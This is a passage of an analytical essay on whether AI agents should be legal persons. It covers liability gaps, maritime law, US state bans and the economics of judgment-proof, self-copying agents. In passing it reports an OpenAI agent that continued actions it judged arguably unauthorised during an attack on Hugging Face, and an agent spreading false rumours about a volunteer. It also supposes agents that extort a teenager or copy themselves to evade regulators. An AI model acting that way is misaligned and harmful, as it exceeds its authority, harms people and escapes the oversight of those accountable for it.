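This argument is about what people need from the law. A separate argument for AI personhood starts from the possibility that an AI system has interests of its own, such as not suffering.

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that temples in India, a river in New Zealand and Ecuador's whole ecosystem already have some form of legal personality. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify". The dispute is about whether making AI systems legal persons would help the people those systems harm.

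The argument for legal personhood first requires a harm for which nobody can be made to pay, or nobody whom the victim can find. Most known cases do not meet this requirement. The injured parties in the court cases had somebody to sue, and every AI system in the recorded incidents had a principal when it acted. Chesterman thinks writers often overstate the gaps in responsibility. A careful baker may deserve no blame for her agent's unforeseeable act, but a legislature can still use strict liability to make her or the deployer pay.

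### How the idea reached the European Parliament

The American law professor Lawrence Solum worked out an early version of this proposal in 1992. He asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and manage money for someone else. One objection was that it could not compensate the beneficiary for its mistakes, and Solum answered that an insurer could. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) quotes his view that the question of legal personhood is "reducible to other questions" about which rights and duties an entity can and should have. It also cites Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argued in 2011 for the legal personality of AI agents, partly because such agents might learn to obey the law.

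The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution without legal force, asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a new legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

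More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because human beings represent and direct a company.

Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant warned in 2017 that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts held that its creditors had no claim against those states. An electronic person might likewise have large debts and no assets to pay them with.

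In 2019 an expert group that advised the Commission on liability concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could and should be held responsible for the harm they cause. It added that a claim against an electronic person would be worthless unless that person had assets. Parliament changed its position in October 2020, stating in a new resolution that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems instead.

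*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) attributes the failure of the 2017 proposal to practical faults: it did not specify which robots would qualify, had too few safeguards to keep humans accountable, and did not explain how the new status would work. The critics had a good case against such a vague proposal. But Parliament's reasoning in 2020 covers only harm that has a human source, and the current argument for personhood concerns harm that has no human source.

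### Agents that outlive their owners

The strongest current case for making an AI system a legal person comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that finds its own funding and pays for its own servers. Its owner dies, the system keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. In other versions, the owner is alive but hides behind anonymous shell companies, or the system is open-source code whose many contributors do not know how it is being used.

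Such an agent may have been useful at first. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that settles disputes between other AI agents and that people still rely on after its owner dies. Later the agent or the world around it changes, and it starts to cause harm. By then it may be as deeply embedded in payments or supply chains as a bank that is too big to fail.

One proposal treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can take apart, whether or not the system has a mind. The bundle includes what the person owes others (responsibilities) and what others owe the person (rights). The proposal is modeled on property. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom showed in 1992 that communities often divide the rights of ownership, so that a villager may use land but not sell it. A society could likewise let an AI system make contracts and subject it to sanctions without letting it vote or assuming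 that it is conscious. Whatever the bundle contains, the system must be *addressable*, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of its acts.

The rights and responsibilities that come with legal personhood depend on its purpose. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017. The local Māori people regard it as an ancestor, and its personhood consists largely of duties that others owe it. An ownerless agent that causes harm would need responsibilities instead, and Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law for these.

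### Suing the ship

A ship can do great damage far from home, and its owner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore allows an action *in rem*, "against a thing", in which a court arrests the ship. If the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the injured party from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues want courts to have a similar power over ownerless agents, such as seizing an agent's operating funds or "arresting" its software.

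An American case, *The China*, is especially relevant to the problem of autonomy. In 1863 the steamship China ran into a brig near New York while a local pilot was in charge. The Supreme Court held the ship liable, even though the law had compelled it to take a pilot and the pilot, not the owners, was at fault.

English courts also arrest ships, but they no longer treat the ship as the defendant. In 1997 the House of Lords decided that an action against a ship is really an action against its owners. A court can therefore seize a ship without regarding it as a person, and a legislature could give courts the same power over an AI agent's bank account.

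The larger difficulty is that nobody would pay to release an ownerless agent. Arresting a ship usually works because the owner wants it back and offers security for the claim. A ship is also valuable and cannot copy itself, whereas the closed bakery's agent has €900 and may run on software that anyone can download. If a court seized the money and ordered the hosting company to switch the agent off, the harm would stop, but the rival would still be €39,100 short.

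### Requiring a human sponsor

A legislature could instead require every AI system to have a sponsor, a human or a company that answers for it. Leibo and colleagues find this insufficient. The sponsor might be an *owner*, who may sell, alter or destroy the system, or a *guardian*, who must act for the system's benefit as directors do for a company. In either role, they argue, the sponsor may escape liability by showing that it did not control or foresee what the system did. This objection is weak because a legislature that can create a new kind of legal person can also make sponsors strictly liable.

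Their better objection is that sponsors die, disappear or hide. But the law leaves fewer things without an owner than their example suggests. When the owner of an agent dies, the agent's account normally passes to the heirs, even if they have never heard of it. When a British company is dissolved, its remaining property generally goes to the Crown. A court can also restore the company to the register, usually within six years, and the law then treats it as if it had never been dissolved. If the bakery were British, the rival could have it restored and sue it for what its agent did while it was dissolved. The bakery would still have only €900, but the rival would have a defendant without the law having to create a new kind of legal person.

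Hidden owners are harder to deal with, though courts have made some progress there too. In 2019 the English High Court froze part of a ransom paid in bitcoin to unidentified hackers. It made the order against "persons unknown".

This leaves agents that never had an owner, or whose history nobody can reconstruct. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* mentions systems that might evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock describes thousands of layers of agents that report to one another, none of which has any relationship with a principal. If such an agent held money and did regular business, legal personhood would usefully allow people to sue it. A court could decide whether the agent had broken a contract and pay the other party from its account, though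 somebody would have to represent the agent in court. This would be a real benefit of personhood, but the situation is much rarer than discussions of responsibility gaps usually imply.

### What an AI system has to lose

Holding an AI system liable is pointless unless the sanction achieves something. Leibo and colleagues expect sanctions to deter other agents, satisfy people's wish for justice, remove faulty systems and correct their behaviour. Besides taking an agent's money, the authorities could cut off its access to networks or revoke a registration that it needs in order to trade. Others would then refuse to deal with it, as they once did with medieval outlaws. Each purpose depends on something different:

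| Purpose | Possible sanction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating the victim | Take money from the agent's account | Enough money in the account |
| Preventing further harm | Switch the agent off or cut its access | Cooperation from the companies that host it |
| Deterrence | Fine the agent | An agent that tries to avoid losing money |
| Correction | Order changes to the agent | Somebody who is able to make them |
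| Retribution | Convict the agent | A public that accepts a machine as a fit target |

The main reason for giving an AI system property is to let it pay compensation. Chesterman observes that a system with duties but no property could not pay damages. If a central fund paid instead, he argues, this would amount to insurance and the system's legal personality would be "a mere formality". Preventing further harm does not require personhood. The authorities can put down a vicious dog without finding it guilty, and a regulator can recall a product or withdraw a licence.

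Deterrence works on companies because the people who run them care about money. According to Chesterman, a fine would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to seek economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself. Releasing such a system would be unwise, since it would break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that property would give AI systems something to lose, but this is true only of a system whose training makes it act to keep what it owns.

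Retribution seems no more promising, since the participants in the American survey on punishing machines mostly doubted that punishment would achieve it.

Even a well-chosen sanction fails if its target can escape it. An agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas a person cannot easily change her fingerprints or her family. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", set up to carry on an old business without its debts. They describe two systems that would make escape harder. In an *individualist* system, every agent has a permanent identity and stands to lose money if it misbehaves. In a *relational* system, an agent can operate only as a member of an organisation and under a supervisor. Its supervisors and colleagues share the consequences when it causes harm, and the agent's copies and descendants inherit its reputation.

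The relational design helps only if the chain of supervisors ends with somebody who has money or a reputation to protect. The victim can sue a sponsor if the chain ends with a human or a company, but if every supervisor is another ownerless agent, the shared sanctions fall on agents that also have no money. Both designs also rely on model developers to refuse service to agents without valid credentials, and a developer cannot refuse somebody who has downloaded its model and runs it on his own machine. Where refusal does work, it acts as a registration requirement, which a legislature could introduce without making AI systems legal persons.

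### Companies and the people behind them

Supporters of AI personhood often reply that companies have no minds either. List, who develops the comparison furthest, regards a company as an agent in its own right because economists can't explain what it does without attributing goals and beliefs to it. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, whose owners had sloppy procedures that no single employee was fully to blame for. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this responsibility gap.

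List nevertheless denies that a responsibility gap is enough to show that an AI system is responsible. When a hurricane causes damage for which hardly any human is responsible, nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. An agent is fit for responsibility only if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgment, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. A company can meet these conditions because it has procedures for deciding what is permissible, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with reasons. List sees no obstacle in principle to an AI system meeting them too, although he does not think existing systems are full moral agents.

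These are conditions for moral responsibility, and legal personhood requires less. A university has the right to hire staff and own buildings because this lets it do useful work, not because it matters morally in its own right. List thinks some AI systems might one day need similar rights to perform their functions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible and is backed by assets or insurance. Where no system qualifies as a moral agent, he would consider strict liability for owners and operators. His proposal would make some AI systems legal persons only under demanding conditions, and would deal with today's systems mainly through the people who use them.

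The comparison with companies also has the weakness that the experts pointed out in 2018. A fine makes a company more careful because its managers and shareholders lose money or their jobs. The rules for companies were written for entities with such people, and an ownerless agent has no managers or shareholders.

Brensing proposes that an AI system run an *operating company* that can make contracts and own assets. A *holding company*, controlled by a human being, would own the operating company, bear the ultimate liability, and have the power to veto decisions or shut the system down. The operating company would keep secure records of important decisions and submit to annual audits. Certain events, such as a crime, would automatically suspend its independence. The operating company would also spend half its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, partly to promote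 the recognition of artificial entities. Brensing is preparing a trial of this structure with a company in Cyprus.

Brensing's structure is a sensible way to record what an AI system does and who can stop it, but it doesn't make the AI system a legal person. The legal person is the company, and existing law already allows companies. The structure also doesn't solve the problem Brensing starts from. He argues that Kolt's proposal to keep a human principal identifiable is no substitute for accountability when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Yet his own structure depends on a human who controls the holding company. If she dies or hides, the operating company has the same problem as any other agent without a principal.

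Some company structures could be used to create ownerless agents on purpose. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that loopholes in American law would allow a limited liability company with no human members. A person would set up the company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, according to Chesterman, who calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured". Brensing reports a sharper objection from Lynn LoPucki, who fears that such companies would help people commit crimes and escape responsibility. If LoPucki is right, easy access to legal personality would create the problem that personhood was supposed to remedy, because principals could use it to disappear.

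### An additional defendant or a substitute

Chesterman objects that making AI systems legal persons would shift responsibility away from the people and companies that bear it now and encourage them to pass their risks to electronic persons. In reply, List argues that directors and employees remain answerable for their own conduct even though their company is a legal person, and that the same could be true of developers and users.

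Which of them is right depends on how a legislature writes the rule. If the AI system replaces its principals as the defendant, the rule protects them. If the system is liable in addition to them, they are no better off in principle but may still benefit in practice. Suppose each defendant pays only its own share, and a court assigns the AI system 15% of the fault for the rival's €40,000 loss. The rival could collect €34,000 from the other defendants but would have to seek the remaining €6,000 from the system. The law could avoid this only by making the principals liable for the system's share too, and the rival would then gain little from having the system as a defendant.

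Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", according to the Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They argue that liability must attach to humans or to existing legal persons such as companies. The rule would depend on how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is. Ordinary fault would be enough for some systems, while others would need strict liability or a regulatory ban.

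A legislature can spread the cost of an AI agent's harm even when the agent has no owner. Hit-and-run accidents present a similar problem, because the driver is unknown and the victim has nobody to sue. Britain's motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates these victims, so the car doesn't need to be a legal person. Deployers of AI agents could finance a similar fund, which would pay the rival whether or not the agent had any money. They would share the cost of an activity from which they profit, and the law wouldn't have to treat them as being at fault.

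The second step of the argument for personhood is therefore hasty. When an ownerless agent causes harm, the victim must be compensated and the agent must be stopped. Having a liable party is one way to achieve both, but a fund can pay the victim and a hosting company can switch off the server without one.

### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity could have duties but no rights, just as infants have rights but few duties. They call such an entity a *legal actor*. The law would treat it as capable of acting and would impose duties on it, but it could not own property or sue. Developers would have to design their AI agents to obey the law even when a user ordered otherwise. In one of their hypothetical cases, a criminal gang tells an agent to find people who have recently made large gains in cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent picks a 16-year-old boy,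 makes fake pornographic images of him and threatens to send them to people he knows. A law-following agent would have refused the gang's order.

Critics say that this treats a tool as if it were responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that people rightly blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They also answer the objection that software has no state of mind by arguing that an intention is largely a disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. A court could look for that disposition, they argue, without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

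Giving AI agents legal duties would help settle what counts as a wrong by software, which a court must know before it can hold a principal vicariously liable. A court could then ask whether the baker's agent had broken a duty by using the rival's prices and, if it had, make the baker or the deployer pay. But O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that their proposal should change the rules on who pays, so a legislature would have to add that change.

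Their proposal has one clear advantage over a registry or a sponsor when the bakery closes. An agent that follows the law would continue to do so after everybody had forgotten about the agent. The size of this advantage depends on the agent's training. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents noted that its actions were arguably unauthorised and continued anyway, so recognising a duty does not guarantee compliance. A duty also does not provide compensation for anyone harmed when the agent breaks it.

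O'Keefe and colleagues admit that enslaved people are the clearest historical examples of beings with legal duties and no rights, and say they mention the example only for completeness. They also wonder whether a society that relied heavily on AI agents could refuse those agents rights indefinitely.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. Weinstock developed the scheme with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph. They took it from medieval English law, which controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed.

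| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | *Pomeranian*: New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a share of workers' tips | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | *Pit bull*: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

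The rules would differ by class of agent. The owner of a "Pomeranian" would correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms, and the owner of a "pit bull" would also face closer regulation. For agents without owners, Weinstock suggests in the Harvard Gazette that a bank's website could turn away any that lack identification, the equivalent of a dog collar. An online shop might let unidentified agents browse but not buy. He hopes that wild agents would then adopt human rules to gain access, as wolves are said to have become tame by waiting for food at the edge of the village. He is also open to some form of legal personhood, which he prefers to call "incorporation".

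The scheme underestimates how hard it is to tell an agent with no owner (a wild animal) from one whose owner has not yet been found (a lost pet). Weinstock's example of a fox, in the Harvard Gazette, is an agent that spread false rumours about a volunteer who had rejected its code. This may be the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. If so, it had an operator, who later admitted to running it and could have switched it off at any time. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents belonged to OpenAI, which identified them as its own within about nine days. If a court made an agent a legal person before its owner was found, the owner might escape responsibility.

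The medieval precedent does not favour personhood either, because the law did not make wolves legal persons so that their victims could sue them. The equivalent of killing the wolf would be to shut down a dangerous agent that has no owner, while preserving its money and records for anyone with a claim. This would also remove most of the advantage of hiding, since an owner would have to come forward to keep the agent.

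### American states that forbid AI personhood

Several American states have decided the question in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine whose legislatures had introduced or passed bans by the end of June:

| State | Status by the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024; a court challenge is pending |
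| Oklahoma | Passed by the House of Representatives in March 2026, by 94 votes to 2 |
| Ohio | Introduced in 2025; pending |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Tennessee, Washington | Pending |

Bills usually lapse if a legislature's term ends before it has passed them, so some of these may have died since.

Laws in Idaho, Utah and North Dakota prevent public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. It quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill and thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Maynard also wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for their accidents. Ohio's *House Bill 469* would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them personhood. Miller (2025), in *Ohio bill would prohibit AI from being declared a person, owning assets*, reports that the bill would also forbid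 people to marry an AI system.

Liability was not always the main concern. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state representative proposed to ban personhood for many things, including AI, the weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review found the same eleven categories in the bills in South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah's law. It criticises all these measures because none expires or provides for a review if the science of AI changes, and it suggests that legislatures should have to renew them after ten years. That would be a small burden, since a ban would still apply in the meantime, and it would keep the question open.

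A ban on legal personhood for AI prevents a company from using an electronic person to avoid liability. California's AB 316 addresses the same worry more directly by removing the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Neither measure makes anyone pay for the harm an ownerless agent causes. Ohio's proposed rule that AI systems can't own assets might help a little, because the €900 in the agent's account would then have to belong to a person, a company or the state, and the rival could try to claim it from them.

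The bans may also miss the easiest way to give an AI system legal powers. A company is already a legal person, and a ban on AI personhood does not necessarily stop the company's founders from letting software run it. If Bayern is right about the loopholes, the founders could then leave the company. To prevent that, a state would need a different rule requiring every company to have at least one human who answers for it.

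## Economic models of AI systems that pay for their own harm

If a legislature let AI systems own property and made them liable for their own debts, a victim's compensation would depend on how much money the system had. Economists who study accident law add that the system's safety would also depend on how much money it had. They treat liability as a price for causing harm. Someone who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damages it saves on average.

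### A precaution that no longer pays

Suppose the baker's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing her rival's €40,000 loss. For €1,500 a year, an outside firm will check the documents the agent uses, which cuts the chance to 5%. On average the check prevents €2,000 of harm a year (5% of €40,000), which is more than it costs, so it is worth buying. If the baker owns the agent and must pay for all the harm it causes, she will buy the check even if she cares nothing for her rival.

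Now suppose the agent is a legal person with €5,000 of capital, and nobody else is liable. When it causes the loss, it pays €5,000 and the rival bears the other €35,000. The check saves the agent only €250 a year (5% of €5,000), so an agent designed to preserve its money will skip it. The check pays again only once the agent's capital reaches €30,000, because 5% of €30,000 is €1,500. (The mill received the extra money the rival paid, so society as a whole lost less than €40,000. The example treats the money as lost altogether, as it would be after a fire.)

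Shavell (1986) worked out the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. He will therefore take too little care, or none if he owns very little.

He will also take part in too many risky activities. If the agent's work is worth €2,000 a year, it should not be running, because even with the check it costs €3,500 a year (€1,500 for the check and an average of €2,000 in remaining harm). But an agent with €5,000 that skips the check pays an average of only €500 a year in damages, so it keeps running at a profit.

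These figures assume strict liability. Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under a negligence rule. An agent that buys the check has then taken reasonable care and owes nothing, while an agent that skips it still has a 10% chance of losing its capital. The check therefore saves it twice as much:

| Agent's capital | Average yearly saving from the check under strict liability | Average yearly saving under negligence |
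|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €250 | €500 |
| €15,000 | €750 | €1,500 |
| €30,000 | €1,500 | €3,000 |
| €40,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |

Since the check costs €1,500, capital of €15,000 is enough under negligence. But this works only if a court can tell that reasonable care required the check, and people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI systems. The rival would also get nothing if the agent bought the check but still caused the loss.

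### Dividing a business into small companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank doubts that minimum capital rules, such as a €30,000 requirement, would work for AI systems. In the abstract of his November 2026 paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and examines when this is compatible with efficient care. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many of them and give each very little money.

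Suppose a chain of bakeries runs 20 purchasing agents through one company with €200,000. With the check, the company expects one loss a year and can nearly always pay in full, so it buys the check for every agent. The chain then moves each agent into a separate company with €10,000. The total capital is the same, but the check now saves each company only €500, and all 20 skip it. The chain spends €30,000 less a year on checks, and its rivals suffer two losses a year on average instead of one.

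Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each entity become ineffective, but the extent depends on how a legislature sets them. A requirement that grew with a company's size would not stop the chain, because each of the 20 small companies would need only a twentieth of the capital, while a single loss would be as large as before. A flat minimum of €30,000 would be harder to get around, because the companies would need €600,000 between them. But it would also exclude agents that could never cause such a loss.

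New York taxi owners divided their businesses in the same way long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which the state's highest court decided in 1966, a pedestrian said a cab had run him down. According to Caddell's case brief *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, William Carlton controlled ten companies, each of which owned two cabs and nothing else. Each cab carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the legal minimum. The pedestrian sued the company that owned the cab, its nine sister companies and Carlton.

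The majority refused to make Carlton pay personally on the existing complaint, but let the pedestrian amend it. The law allows people to form companies to limit their liability, and the majority thought the legislature should decide whether the minimum insurance was too low. Judge Keating dissented because Carlton had "intentionally undercapitalized" the companies to avoid paying for accidents that were bound to happen. Carlton's fleet was not an extreme case, since another New York court had considered a family with 150 taxi companies in *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958).

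Courts can make a company's owners pay if they have used it for fraud or injustice, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that limited liability already encourages carelessness that company law has trouble controlling, and that similar protection for AI would make this worse. Carlton had to buy two cabs and find drivers for every company he formed, whereas someone who divides a business among AI agents has almost no such costs.

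### One defect in a thousand agents

Many AI entities may run on the same model, so a single defect can make all of them cause harm at once. Suppose 1,000 agents with €5,000 each use a model with a 1% chance a year of developing a defect that would make each agent cause a €40,000 loss. The agents could pay €5 million of the €40 million in total harm. The developer could halve the chance of a defect by spending €150,000 a year on extra tests, which would prevent an average of €200,000 of harm a year.

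None of the agents' owners can test the model as thoroughly as its developer, but they could pay the developer more for a safer one. If every agent could pay in full for the harm it causes, a safer model would save each agent €200 a year, and together they would be willing to pay up to €200,000 extra. If each agent has only €5,000, it saves only €25, or €25,000 across all agents, so the developer won't spend €150,000 to make the model safer. Limited liability for the agents therefore also weakens customers' pressure on the developer, so the decisive incentive has to come from the developer's own liability. Zucca argues that developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

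He compares this arrangement to a *securitisation*, in which a bank makes loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A bank that keeps no share of the loans has little reason to check whether the borrowers can repay. The developer is like the bank and the victims are like the investors, but unlike investors, the victims can't charge for the risk they bear.

Financial rules make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk. If the developer in the example had to pay 5% of the €35 million that the agents could not pay, the tests would save it only €8,750 a year. The tests would pay for themselves only if the developer bore at least about 86% of the shortfall. That percentage comes from invented figures, but Zucca also concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer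 bear the full harm.

Shared defects also make insurance harder. An insurer that covers 1,000 unrelated risks, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, can expect about ten claims a year. If one defect causes all the harm, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and then 1,000 at once.

Capital rules can miss such events altogether. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If a legislature applied this standard to AI entities, they would not need to hold any capital against a defect with a one-in-300 chance. Zucca warns that there could then be almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

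### Companies run by software

These problems can arise without AI personhood, because a company is already a legal person with limited liability. Shawn Bayern's plan for a company without human members relies on an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. Matthew Scherer, who studied the laws of New York and other states, concluded that the plan would not work, but he agreed that a program could effectively control a company. Bayern has also described a version with two companies, in which the founder makes each company a member of the other and then leaves both, so each still has a member.

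Lynn LoPucki, whom Blycha and colleagues cite, argues that such companies could put algorithms beyond the effective reach of regulation, as well as help people escape responsibility. It is uncertain whether courts would accept two empty companies that exist only as each other's members. Bayern's plans also rely on the loose rules for limited liability companies. Delaware requires the directors of ordinary corporations to be human beings, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

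Legislatures may remove some of these obstacles. In Delaware, a draft bill that would let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a "non-human corporation" that could own assets and sign contracts without having shareholders. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability would protect the company's first creditors, but perhaps not someone the company harmed three years later.

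Milei defended the idea in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had objected that an AI system cannot go to prison. Milei answered that a victim is better off with "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than with no protection. He added that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI system, as Harari had also suggested, an AI company should be more careful than a human executive.

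The first answer is right only if the company has enough money and the victim has nobody better to sue. Milei's statement proposes no minimum capital. The second answer leaves out Shavell's point. A company with €5,000 goes bankrupt whether it owes €6,000 or €40,000, so it has no added reason to prevent the larger loss. Bankruptcy also ends the company, but the software that ran it may keep running.

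### Companies that copy themselves

*Human Indignity* (2018) warned that an AI-run company could create a legally independent "suicidal corporation", which would carry out an illegal task and then cease to exist. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute develop this worry in a December 2026 paper on what they call *machine corporations*, or M-corps.

As Markovic describes their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States and Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges and moves money to sister companies, including new ones founded to hold it. An M-corp risks at most a fine or dissolution, while at a competitor run by people, someone could also go to prison.

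Copying makes the judgment-proof problem worse because an agent can move its money to a copy, and only money that a court can reach counts as capital. If the baker's agent had €30,000 but could move all except €900 to a copy before the rival won its case, the check would save it only €45 a year. Inspecting an agent's capital once, when it registers, would therefore achieve little unless somebody else held the money where the agent could not move it.

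The scenario Hoel and Aguirre describe is possible but has not happened. Human fraudsters already hide money in sister companies, and courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat creditors. But courts do this case by case, while software could found companies and move money much faster. The danger is greatest when no human controls the group of companies, because then nobody can be imprisoned for directing its crimes.

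For this reason, as Markovic reports, Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have a known person who controls it in practice and answers for its acts. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play this role. Such a person might be as unable to pay as the company. The threat of prison could still make her careful, which is why Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies. But it would be unfair to imprison her for an act she could neither foresee nor stop.

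### Who covers the shortfall

The proposed remedies differ in who would pay the rival and in what has to be true for them to work:

| Remedy | Who pays the €40,000 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of €30,000 | The agent pays €30,000 and the rival bears the rest | The money stays within a court's reach, and owners can't avoid the minimum by dividing the business |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer can tell how careful the agent is, and the agents do not all fail at once |
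| Owner's liability for the remainder | The agent, then its owner | Someone can find the owner, who has money and some control over the agent |
| Developer's liability for the remainder | The agent, then the developer | The harm comes from a defect in the model, and the developer can pay |

A minimum capital requirement protects people by keeping out agents with little to lose, but some of those agents would do more good than harm. For this reason, Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best minimum is lower than the harm a party might cause. His example, from an earlier article, was a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but would cause only $100,000 on average. A $2 million minimum would exclude firms willing to pay the $100,000.

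Insurance needs much less capital, but an agent with €5,000 has little reason to buy it. Seven-eighths of the premium would cover the €35,000 that the agent could not pay itself, so the law would have to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the agent uses the check, it can charge €4,000 a year without the check and €2,000 with it. The check then saves the agent €2,000, the same as it saves a fully liable owner, and the agent can afford both the check and the premium.

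If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and full coverage removes even the original €250 incentive. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a capital requirement. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied data from American states for 1970 to 1998 and found evidence that car insurance had increased traffic deaths by making drivers less careful. Insurers could watch an AI agent more closely than a driver, since the agent can keep a log of everything it does, but they would find it harder to know whether an agent that passed its tests will behave well in new circumstances.

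Making the owner pay whatever the agent cannot would restore the full incentive. With the baker liable for the other €35,000, the check again prevents €2,000 of combined losses to her and her agent. For a divided business, Zucca would combine the liability of all entities under common control, so the chain could no longer protect itself by using 20 companies. Both rules remove much of the protection that separate legal persons gave the owner. They also rely on her being able to pay, and an owner who expects to be liable may move her money out of reach.

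Arbel and colleagues propose a milder form of owner liability. Their *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would have human owners but AI managers. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so that an injured party could trace it to the owners. The owners might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise the company would pay from its own assets. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to protect those assets because the managers need money for computing power, and expect badly run companies to go out of business.

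Competition would favor careful A-corps only if A-corps paid for the harm they caused. With €5,000 of capital, an A-corp that skips the check spends an average of €500 a year on damages, while one that buys the check spends €1,750 on the check and damages together. The careless company is €1,250 a year better off, so competition would tend to eliminate the careful one. Traceable ownership helps a victim find a defendant, but A-corps would still need enough capital or insurance to pay the damages.

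Zucca mainly proposes making developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to cover it. The new EU rules on defective products already do part of this, but they don't cover losses like the rival's. Novelli (2023), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, objects that strict liability for producers could discourage innovation, especially where the damage is unexpectedly large. He suggests that giving AI systems legal personality and their own assets could protect creditors instead.

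The objection has some force when a model benefits many people who don't pay its developer, because the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. But separate assets protect creditors only up to the value of those assets. In the example of the shared defect, they would cover €5 million of the €40 million, and the victims would in effect subsidise the innovation with the other €35 million. A government that wants to support AI development could use public money instead, which would preserve the developer's reason to test.

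A regulator could also require the check. This works even if the agent has no money, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile. As Shavell points out, a party that only has to follow safety rules doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so too many agents would operate.

### Agents with nobody to deter

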